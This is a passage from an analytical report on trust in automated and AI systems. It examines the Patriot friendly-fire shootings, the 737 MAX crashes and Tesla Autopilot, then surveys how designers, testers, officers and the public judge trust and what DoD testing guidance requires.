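| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that its crew did not know about |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery could check encrypted replies but lacked the codes for unencrypted ones |
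| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq |
| Rules of engagement | They did not stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft |
| Isolated battery | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at identifying false alarms |
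| Routes and airspace control | Planners had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were |
| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading about flying without IFF |

The board called the isolated battery "autonomous" because its crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The term did not mean that the machine was working without the crew. The board thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

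The board concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the misclassification. The effect of the missing codes for unencrypted replies is harder to judge, because the board thought the Tornado most likely did not reply because of a power failure, which might have stopped both kinds of reply.

Only one of the eight factors mentions trust, and it also includes the instructions to react quickly and engage early. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. The crew's reliance on the first classification was therefore a cause of the deaths, as was the fault in the aircraft's IFF.

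Sources disagree on how long the crew could have delayed. The board says they had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, while Razin and Alexander say that operators in both of the 2003 shootings had time to examine the tracks and stop the engagement. The board's figure deserves the most weight because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. Even a minute is short for people who think a missile is coming towards them and cannot easily ask anyone else what it is.

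### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders trusted Patriot less. According to Hawley, they had crews put launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference with a radar produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so readying a launcher was enough to make it fire. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

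Overtrust does not explain this order well. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot, and knowing more accurately how often Patriot misclassifies tracks would not have helped him realise that "ready" meant "fire". Standby was supposed to give people the final decision, but the system's design let them make that decision without realising it. Trust is more relevant to why nobody destroyed the interceptors in flight. The Army's board of inquiry thought there was enough evidence to justify destroying them and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

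Hawley's two accounts of the incident differ slightly. In 2007 he wrote that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but in 2017 he wrote that the missile track was false and the interceptor found the aircraft afterwards. Testers might find the first failure by flying more types of aircraft past the radar, but they would probably need to recreate the interference to find the second. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

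The Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, then took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, people could have died because the new rule kept crews from using a system that was very good at its main job.

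### What the Army had tested

Razin and Alexander count hundreds of simulated aircraft tracks in Patriot's testing before the war, but only a few intercepts and tens of passes by live aircraft. Coalition aircraft then flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 or so deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

Patriot's two shootings in 41,000 sorties amount to one in 20,500, so more than 99.99% of friendly sorties passed without one. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would have needed about 61,500 friendly sorties without a shooting to show that the rate was lower than this, which is more than the coalition flew in the whole war. But US Patriots engaged only 11 targets, so the two shootings were also 18% of their engagements. A commander deciding whether to let Patriot fire would need this second figure, although a pilot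 planning a single sortie would care more about the rate per sortie.

Testers had found the fault despite its low rate of 1 in 20,500. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Engineers did not fully fix this in later software, and the information was not added to training or procedures. Users either were not told or did little about it.

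The Army assumed that operators would make up for these errors. According to Hawley, nobody tested whether they could.

Hawley examined about 20 years of the Army's assessments of how well soldiers could use Patriot. The early ones dealt mainly with controls and displays, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. The methods changed little as new software turned operators into supervisors of a mostly automatic system. When tests showed that soldiers were having trouble, officials often called it a training issue that they could fix later, but most of these problems were never fixed. The Army also classified soldiers' performance as "supportability" rather than system performance, which made it easier to treat as secondary.

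The tests before the war had other gaps. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) explains in *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System* that it had only one suitable simulator, so testers could examine only one battery at a time. They could not see how a whole battalion shared information or passed on orders, and a misunderstood order between a battalion and its batteries led to the F/A-18 shooting. DOT&E also reported that the newest version of Patriot finished its operational test without demonstrating that it could fire missiles in rapid succession, as crews were supposed to do against ballistic missiles.

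The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Air defence systems shared much less information than people tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third was how Patriot operated. The Army had trained operators to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but the war had over 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Only this third shortfall is about trust, and only partly. More sceptical crews would still have had an unreliable IFF system and a poor view of the airspace.

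### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX case concerns how much designers can expect of pilots. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It lowered the nose automatically when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too high relative to the oncoming air. In both accidents, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

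Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this work in its 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. In a simulator, Boeing moved the aircraft's stabiliser as MCAS would and checked whether pilots could cope. It relied on assumptions that American regulators accepted:

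1. Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counteract it with the normal controls.
2. Doing so would not require exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots would immediately trim the aircraft to reduce the force they had to apply.
4. They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

The simulation left out the sensor failure that could cause the activation. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also triggered the stall warning, which shakes the pilot's control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of these problems was real while the nose kept dropping. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions, and recommended that regulators require manufacturers to account for all the alerts a failure could cause.

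The US House transportation committee later found that Boeing had evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond quickly. Regulators' guidance allowed about four seconds for a pilot to respond. In a Boeing simulator session in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. This was a good reason to test more pilots with the other alarms sounding, although one slow response does not show how most pilots would react.

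The Indonesian pilots could not have trusted MCAS too much, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. After their crash, Boeing and the American aviation regulator told pilots to use an existing procedure, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Knowing about MCAS was not enough to save the Ethiopian crew, who switched off the motor but could not move the stabiliser by hand, and later turned the motor back on.

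Investigators still disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. The NTSB had criticised Boeing's assumptions, but it later complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The two criticisms are compatible, because Boeing could have been wrong to rely on the pilots even if they could have handled the emergency better.

### Tesla Autopilot

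Autopilot steers a Tesla within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla told drivers this in the manual and on the car's screen. For years, the car checked their attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which does not show whether the driver is looking at the road. The public findings contain little about any tests Tesla ran beforehand to see whether drivers would keep watching.

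The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. In 59 of 109 crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use Autopilot. This left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the car needed less supervision than it did.

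In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger alerts and other controls through a software update. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether this was enough, partly because drivers had to opt in to some of the changes and could easily reverse them. In October 2025, the agency began investigating Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving software after reports that cars using it had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. That investigation concerns the software's reliability at least as much as the drivers.

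The 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, shows why it is useful to separate trust from reliance. Autopilot steered a car into a motorway barrier and the driver died. The NTSB blamed the system's limitations and the driver's failure to respond, probably because a game on his phone distracted him and he relied too much on Autopilot. It also faulted Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers. The driver had previously complained that the car steered towards the barrier at that spot, so he seems to have known about the fault and still not watched the road there. A trust questionnaire might have recorded his doubts, and a better monitoring system might have detected that he was not looking.

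In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, two thirds responsible. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed Autopilot misleadingly. The department dropped its threat to suspend Tesla's sales licence in February 2026, after the company stopped using the name in its California marketing.

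None of this shows whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous overall. To find out, researchers would need to know how often people crash per mile driven with Autopilot on, and how often similar drivers in similar cars crash without it on the same kinds of road. The crashes investigators see are also not a representative sample. According to NHTSA, Tesla mainly learns of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device, which happens in only about 18% of the crashes that police record.

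### Hindsight and selection

Accident investigators know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. In an experiment published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure 19th-century war and judge how likely each possible outcome had been. When he told them that a particular outcome had happened, they rated it more likely and were largely unaware that knowing the result had influenced them.

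Hawley accuses the Army's board of this bias for recommending the reprimand over the F/A-18. The war's figures support him to some extent. US Patriots fired ten times at what the system classified as a ballistic missile, and nine of those targets were real missiles, so someone who saw such a track had good reason to believe it. Checking was still worthwhile if there was time, because the consequences of a mistake were very serious.

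Studying only accidents also creates a selection problem, which would remain even if investigators could forget the outcome. Suppose 1,000 Patriot crews each see a false missile track, and the Army has trained 900 of them to trust the system (these figures are invented). If the training makes no difference and one crew in 100 fires, there will be ten shootings, nine of them by crews trained to trust the system. An investigator who studied only the shootings could easily mistake that training for the cause. To learn whether the training mattered, she would also have to study the 990 crews that held their fire and find out why they did.

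The real Patriot evidence has the same gap. The Army trained its crews to trust the system in general, including the crews that stopped ballistic missiles. Nobody has published a count of the false tracks that crews questioned and did not fire on.

The day before the 737 MAX crash in Indonesia, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. An extra pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. Investigators could not have told from the crash alone whether recovery was possible. The earlier flight shows that pilots could sometimes recover, but it does not support the assumption that an ordinary crew of two would do so quickly.

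### Whether "overtrust" blames the wrong people

Critics of the term "overtrust" argue that it shifts responsibility from a system's designers to its operators. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had little control. For example, *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts how the US Navy initially blamed the crew of the USS John McCain for a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

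Press coverage of Patriot sometimes shifted the emphasis of the official findings. The Register quoted a description of the crew that shot down the Tornado as "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology", although the RAF's board had found that the crew was fully trained. SpaceNews began its summary of the Defense Science Board's findings with Patriot's excessive autonomy and listed poor identification and information sharing as other factors, although the Defense Science Board had put identification first.

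Hawley attributes the shootings partly to operators' unwarranted trust, but he traces that trust to decisions made years earlier. Designers automated functions without working out what this would leave for operators to do, or whether they could do it, which is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse of automation. The Army then taught crews to follow drills and put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army board of inquiry that Hawley cites also concluded that crews trained to so low a standard should not be operating such a deadly weapon.

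The criticism goes too far if it treats every operator as helpless. A driver who plays a game on a motorway is making a choice, even if a better car would have stopped him. The practical question is which change would prevent the next accident. Razin and Alexander point out that many factors contributed to each Patriot shooting and that removing any one of them would have prevented it. Any of these factors can therefore count as a cause, so an investigator has reason to focus on the ones that are easiest to fix reliably. Loading the correct IFF codes is easier than keeping a crew alert through months of uneventful watches.

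### Which claims survive

Evidence from before an accident is less affected by hindsight. Patriot's misclassifications appeared in operational tests before 2003, and IFF failures appeared in training exercises. Hawley had also written a paper in 1992 warning about how the Army used automation. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. But this is Hawley's own account, and nobody has counted similar warnings that proved wrong. He says researchers in his field can predict what kinds of errors people will make much better than when or how often.

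Later tests are less subject to selection bias than accident investigations, because testers observe crews whether or not anyone dies. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, Hawley's team saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and conditions likely to cause them, that resembled those of 2003. In a later test, as in two earlier ones, DOT&E found that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. These results are good evidence that the 2003 problems were not just the mistakes of two unlucky crews. They are weaker evidence about trust, because the crews in the 2006 test were also poorly trained and the software was new.

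Overtrust explains only some of the accidents in these three sets. It partly explains the Tornado case, since waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. It is a poor explanation for the F/A-18 case and does not explain the Indonesian crash. Many Tesla drivers clearly relied on Autopilot too much, but some may have been bored or distracted rather than convinced that the car could drive itself.

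The evidence better supports the claim that each organization relied on untested assumptions about what people would do. The Army expected operators to catch Patriot's errors without testing whether they could. Boeing expected pilots to counter MCAS but tested them without the alarms that would accompany a real failure. Tesla expected drivers to keep watching the road, but its monitoring could not show whether they did. Boeing's simulations and Tesla's monitoring methods are documented, so this evidence depends little on how an investigator judges people's decisions afterwards. The evidence about Patriot depends more heavily on Hawley's review of old test reports.

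These three cases were selected because they ended in accidents. Many systems that have never had a serious accident probably also rest on untested assumptions, so the cases do not show how often such an assumption leads to disaster. Records of near misses would help. For Patriot, they would include every false track that a crew recognised in time and what made the crew doubt it.

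## What designers, developers, deployers and users each mean by trust

Before the Boeing 737 MAX could return to service, regulators had to approve the redesigned aircraft and passengers had to be willing to board it. American Airlines told the public that its first flight with the redesigned aircraft carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate gives this as an example of an argument aimed at the public, since the passenger list was irrelevant to regulators. The list was still some evidence of safety, because the crew knew more about the aircraft than most passengers did and people rarely put their families on a plane they think is unsafe. But it did not show whether the crew's confidence was justified.

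### Different arguments for different audiences

Tate argues that each group needs its own case for trusting a system. A vendor wants to know that the system will be profitable and its liability risk acceptable. A buyer wants it to be safe and worth the price. A regulator checks that it complies with laws and standards, and the public wants to know that it will not harm people who never bought it. For a military system, Congress also wants justification for the spending.

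These groups can read the same evidence and reach different conclusions. Tate points out that a regulator protecting public safety might tolerate less risk of injury from a self-driving car than an insurer would, probably because an insurer can set premiums to cover a predictable rate of injuries. The car's safety also depends on nearby drivers, who act on what they expect it to do. They need an accurate idea of its behaviour, although nobody trains them or gives them a manual.

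The table combines Tate's account with evidence from interviews, surveys and accidents. The last column generalises from a small number of cases.

| Group | What they could lose | What persuades them | What they tend to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Years of work on a system that people cannot use properly | Trials in which the design suits the task | How much training the design requires |
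| Developers and vendors | Payment, future sales, lawsuits | Results that meet the specification | Conditions and users outside the specification |
| Testers and regulators | Their credibility, if they approve something unsafe | Repeatable results and compliance with standards | Whether users can understand the results |
| Commanders and other deployers | The mission, their people, civilian lives, their careers | Precision, human control, outside oversight | How far their own orders shape what crews do |
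| Users | Their lives, their time, work they take pride in | Their own experience and colleagues' accounts | Rare failures that nobody they know has seen |
| The public | Safety and money, often without any choice | Reputation and the institution behind the system | The system's technical limits |

### Interviews in British defence

For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) of the University of Southampton asked ten people in defence and security what they meant by trust. They held the hour-long online interviews over a year, with help from a research director at an unnamed defence organisation. The interviewees were a former Air Force test engineer who had become a regulator, two Army majors (one of them a helicopter pilot), an Army reservist, a designer of underwater vehicles, a human factors engineer, two researchers on human-autonomy teams, an adviser on gun systems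 and a head of innovation in counter-terrorism policing.

The researchers found three ways of talking about trust. In *absolute* trust, a person hands over control completely. The vehicle designer called trust "the ability to be hands off". *Interactional* trust is conditional and changes with experience. The helicopter pilot described trust as starting at a certain level, then rising or falling with later dealings. *Self-based* trust depends on the person's ability to check the system and take over from it. This kind of trust mattered most to the police participant.

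Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard report that less senior people and those in land forces tended towards absolute trust, pilots towards self-based trust, and technical and intelligence staff towards interactional trust. They attribute this to training, since soldiers learn to act on orders and pilots learn to rely on their own judgement. They conclude that absolute trust is not a workable goal in defence.

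The explanation is plausible, but ten interviews are weak evidence for it. The only serving soldiers identified by rank are majors. The clearest statement of obedient trust, "I trust something because I'm told to", came from the regulator, who had spent 23 years in the Air Force. One major's quotations illustrate all three kinds of trust, so the scheme is probably better for classifying statements than for classifying people. The same officer might happily hand over a routine task and try out new equipment during an exercise, but insist on keeping control when lives are at stake.

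In the interviews, people in different jobs wanted to know different things. The regulator wanted a system to behave the same way when given the same inputs. The pilot asked how the system would alert him that it was failing, and whether its performance would decline gradually or collapse. A success rate would help with the regulator's concern but would not answer either of the pilot's questions.

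The regulator also wanted users to stop expecting to predict exactly what a system will do, and instead trust that it will achieve the right outcome. This is reasonable for software that plans its own route across an empty sea. But a pilot flying alongside an uncrewed aircraft needs to predict its route, because an unexpected turn could cause a collision.

Technical knowledge did not prevent misplaced trust. An engineer who worked with underwater vehicles admitted treating them like sheepdogs with some basic intuition, despite knowing how they were programmed. The adviser on gun systems said that his colleagues had added automation to help users but had not trained those users enough.

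The regulator said that many operators do not understand probabilities or graphs, so his colleagues were looking at visual indicators instead. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard recommend such visual aids and better explanations to increase trust. These aids would be more useful if they could also reduce trust. For example, an icon could warn the naval operator without any statistics by turning amber when the boat detector enters a crowded harbour, rather than always staying green and only reassuring her.

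### Trust as testers see it

In 2025, the Pentagon's Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering published a guidebook on testing autonomous systems. Its section "Perspectives on Trust" separates personal trust from trustworthiness, which testers can measure more objectively. A trustworthy system must first perform well. It must also be safe, secure, reliable, available, maintainable and understandable. It must report problems it cannot handle and let people take control when something goes wrong.

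According to the guidebook, testers should find out when a system works, when it does not, and when its performance is uncertain. Uncertain cases are easy to leave out of a report, but they matter to users. An operator who reads "not tested in fog" knows to be careful there, but without that note may assume that the 95% applies in fog too.

The guidebook lists ten kinds of people who may need to understand the system: operators, maintainers, engineers, programmers, managers, teammates, allies, mission commanders, operational commanders and testers. The system's interfaces should give each of them enough information to do their job. This makes Tate's point about audiences testable. Testers could ask a maintainer to diagnose a fault, and a commander to decide whether to send the aircraft, from the information on their screens. The list omits bystanders, although the guidebook mentions elsewhere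 that systems will have to work around them.

The guidebook leaves military leaders to manage differences in people's experience, training and personality through education and training. Testers may measure personal trust, but the guidebook does not explain how to improve it. This division is sensible, since testers cannot retrain a navy's personnel. But testers may leave a problem to a commander who assumes that testing has dealt with it. Army officials similarly left many of Patriot's problems to later training.

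The guidebook also says that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. This formally gives those groups more at stake but does not determine who is blamed after an accident. After the F/A-18 shooting, for instance, the Army's board wanted an officer reprimanded.

### What senior officers want from AI

For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Future generals and admirals come from this group. Each officer read nine descriptions of the Army using a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in the technology from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"). Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including the technology's precision, how many civilians died and who regulated the technology. Because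 the variation was random, the average difference in trust between two versions of a feature estimates that feature's effect. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
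| Full autonomy instead of a mix of human and machine control | −0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Precision is the feature closest to what a reliability test measures. It mattered, but civilian deaths had almost three times the effect. This comparison depends on the range of each feature, and a smaller range of deaths would probably have had a smaller effect. Where the AI operated (on the ground, in the air or in space) and which other countries had adopted it made no clear difference.

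Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The officers surveyed seem to have meant more than this, since regulation affected their ratings even when precision was held constant. However, the descriptions they read included the results of using the technology. An officer who gave a low rating after reading about hundreds of civilian deaths may have been condemning the result more than predicting what the technology would do next. Commanders don't know the death toll when they authorise a system, so a better survey would give predicted casualties and ask officers separately whether they expect the system to work as claimed and whether they would authorise it.

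Some officers would not fully trust AI whatever its test results. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI would be a big part of the future. Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI also trusted it more, by 0.14, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. Lushenko suggests that approval by politicians may shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong, which a reliable system alone would not do.

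The descriptions cover technology that Army forces use in battle, although Lushenko presents the results as findings about strategic decisions. The results are better evidence about which weapons and sensors senior officers would accept than about whether those officers would take an AI's advice on going to war.

### What happens when people hear that a system is well tested

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured behaviour as well as attitudes. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who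 had attended university and had taken part in a 2022 survey by Horowitz and Kahn, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not. The matched members of the public changed theirs about equally often, 11.7% and 11.4% of the time, although the description did make a difference across all 9,000. (The paper's summary table gives overall rates about twice as high for both groups.)

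Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But they had randomised whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, and the cadets were responding to a label. Outside the experiment, the label is a reasonable guide because a well-tested system usually deserves more trust. The result still shows that a claim of testing can change what users do even when it carries no information, which makes the claim useful to sellers as well as testers.

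The cadets were less likely to follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong on the easier pictures, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Training is one possible explanation, but the cadets were also all American, took part three years later and were better at the task. In practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the public. The public's score was barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores too, but acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference.

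They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them accept good advice. The 45% figure is probably misleading, because it seems to count cadets whose first answer was right and agreed with the AI, and who therefore had nothing to change. Each cadet saw five easier pictures and got AI advice on about 44% of them, which makes roughly 519 trials, and the analysis includes nearly all of them (516).

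General attitudes toward AI would not have predicted these results. The two groups had almost the same average score for trust in AI, 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public. The cadets were more excited about AI but also more worried about its dangers. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while members of the public who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 points.

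Measuring attitudes to "AI" in general also hides how attitudes differ between its uses. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed Americans in 2018 and 2020 about self-driving vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence separately. According to its subtitle, familiarity breeds "both trust and contempt", so acquainting the public with a system might not make people trust it more.

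### How trust spreads

Most people who have to trust a system will never test it or read a test report. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says that other users and the system's reputation, including gossip, influence a person's trust. This also applies to people who never operate the system, such as a ship's crew who depend on what the operator tells them.

A system's reputation can differ greatly from its reliability, because people report some events more often than others. Suppose a detector works well on 90 watches and badly on 10. If operators mention one good watch in ten but every bad one, a newcomer will hear nine good stories and ten bad ones, and may conclude that the detector works less than half the time. If three colleagues describe the same failure, it may sound like three failures. Stories can also make a system look better than it is. F-16 pilots could hear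 from colleagues the ground collision system had saved, but not from those it had failed to save.

Reputation also passes between unrelated products. One of the researchers whom Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard interviewed said that someone always has a story about a satnav and uses it as a reason to distrust a new system. A brand can instead give people a reason to trust a new system. A company's record is useful evidence if the same engineers used the same methods on the new product, but weak evidence if the company bought the software from someone else. The brand name itself can also mislead, as American regulators thought "Autopilot" did.

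In a military unit, a machine joins people who already know each other well. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) notes that soldiers in the best small units can recognise each other in the dark by outline and gait. One of the majors in the Southampton study said he would make contingency plans for a fellow commander who kept failing to turn up, but would find it easier to discard a vehicle that let him down. A new system may therefore get fewer chances than a new soldier, even if both make the same mistakes.

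Leaders can influence whether people trust a system, but they cannot order them to trust it. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* warns that the chain of command does not guarantee trust, and that distrust can slow decisions such as approving targets. Lushenko describes people trusting AI "by proxy", after watching others use it, and suggests that some may adopt a system because of what their superiors expect. A commander who tells crews to use the detector and then sees them all using it has learned very little about whether they trust it. She would learn more by asking when they last ignored it and why.

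People outside the armed forces often have to rely on the institution behind a system. In a survey of Americans published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (2019), respondents most trusted the US military and universities to build AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but that supporters of different parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A scientist's assurance that a system is safe may therefore persuade one party's supporters more than the other's.

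People who cannot check a system themselves can reasonably rely on an institution. But this trust is not very specific to the system, since an army can deserve its reputation for discipline and still buy a poor boat classifier.

### One test report and several readers

Suppose the navy's contract requires the uncrewed aircraft to complete at least 90% of its searches (all the figures in this example are invented). Testers fly 200 searches and the aircraft completes 194, or 97%. Even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 94%. The developer has good evidence that the aircraft meets the contract, and asks for payment.

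In 30 of the completed searches, the software met something it could not handle and asked the operator to take over. The report rightly counts these searches as completed, because the contract allows the operator to help. But each test operator was watching only one aircraft, and the naval operator will be watching four. If each aircraft asks for help on 15% of its searches, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the four will do so on the same watch is

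1 − 0.85⁴ − 4 × 0.15 × 0.85³ ≈ 11%.

Two requests on one watch might come hours apart. But if fog causes most requests, they are not independent, and all four aircraft may need her at once.

The report does not give her enough information because it leaves out how much warning she will get, what usually causes a request, and what the aircraft does if she is too busy to answer. The testers could probably find the first two easily in their records of the 30 requests. To find out whether she can handle several requests at once, they would have to run new trials in which ordinary operators supervise four aircraft each.

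The developer does not need those trials to show that the aircraft meets the contract, but its engineers need the recordings of the 30 requests and the six failed searches to fix the causes. A designer might use the same recordings to decide that the aircraft should circle and wait instead of handing over immediately. The commander could use the 15% figure to decide how many aircraft to give each operator. With two aircraft, the chance that both ask for help on the same watch is about 2%, if the requests are independent.

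### Conflicts of interest and missing information

Some disagreements about trust would disappear if both sides read the same data and believed them. If the operator distrusts the aircraft because nobody has told her how much warning it gives, the testers can tell her. Other disagreements would remain, because the two sides want different things.

Suppose the vendor sells the aircraft by promising that one operator can run four of them. A trial with four aircraft might show that the navy needs twice as many operators, which would make the aircraft a much worse bargain. The vendor therefore has a reason to avoid the trial, and a clearer report would not remove that reason. This is a strong argument for independent government test teams, the guidebook's main audience.

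Vendors gain from trust, but they can also lose from overtrust if they have to pay for accidents. Let *G* be a vendor's extra profit when customers trust its system more than it deserves, *D* the extra harm that results, and *s* the share of that harm the vendor pays for. Encouraging overtrust is profitable when

*G* > *s* × *D*.

A Miami jury found Tesla one third responsible for a fatal crash, so *s* was one third, at least for the ordinary damages. A vendor with that share would still profit from a decision that earned it an extra $1 million and caused $2 million in extra harm. The formula leaves out damage to the vendor's reputation, which gives companies with many future customers more reason to be careful. But a vendor may be able to reduce *s* without making anyone safer, for example by printing a warning that it knows few people will follow.

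Users have their own interests. A researcher in the Southampton study said many aircrew want to fly and drop the bombs themselves rather than watch a system do it. A pilot who says she does not trust the software may mean that it performs badly, or that it is taking over the work she joined to do. If testers do not find out which she means, engineers may spend months fixing software that already works.

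Deployers and users can want different things from the same machine. The vehicle designer in that study said trust includes confidence that the equipment will come back, whether or not it completes its mission. That makes sense for the owner of an expensive vehicle carrying secret data, but soldiers relying on a robot to guard their flank would rather it stayed. More testing can show how often the robot retreats, but it can't determine when the robot should retreat.

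The public may suffer losses that none of the other groups counts. If the boat classifier wrongly marks a fishing boat as suspicious, the navy loses an hour of a patrol vessel's time and the crew may lose a day's catch. The navy could know exactly how often this happens and still accept more of these mistakes than the fishermen would.

Missing information and conflicting interests can look the same to the person affected. The National Academies committee points out that people may distrust a well-performing AI system because it acts on information they cannot see, and that different units' goals can conflict. Suppose an aircraft leaves the naval operator's search area because another ship needs it more urgently. If she does not know about the other ship, the aircraft will seem unreliable, and a one-line explanation on her screen would correct that. But she may know about the other ship and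 still think her own search matters more, in which case she needs a way to challenge the decision.

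## What test organisations do beyond reliability testing

The testers of the hypothetical naval aircraft showed that it met its contract, but did not find out whether one operator could handle four of them. The Pentagon has tried to close such gaps. Its operational test office issued a manual of requirements in December 2024, and its research and engineering office published two advisory guidebooks in 2025.

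### What the 2024 manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers who judge whether such a system is effective and suitable must examine how people use it, including:

1. whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, even when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform well;
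2. whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it;
3. whether users have good enough instructions and support;
4. how well the people and the system work as a team.

The requirement about unexpected behaviour is probably the most valuable, because it targets the kind of untested assumption about people that the Army made with Patriot and Boeing made with the 737 MAX.

Testers must also evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". This is badly worded, because a tester who took it literally could record overtrust as a success. An operator who believes every mark a detector puts on her screen has plenty of confidence in the detector.

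These requirements set no pass mark and no minimum number of operators, so a weak programme could meet them. But the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering argues in its September 2025 guidebook that policy should specify outcomes and processes instead of particular metrics, because people start to aim for whatever number they are judged by. For example, if crews had to average 5 on a trust scale, a developer could reach that score by making the screen friendlier.

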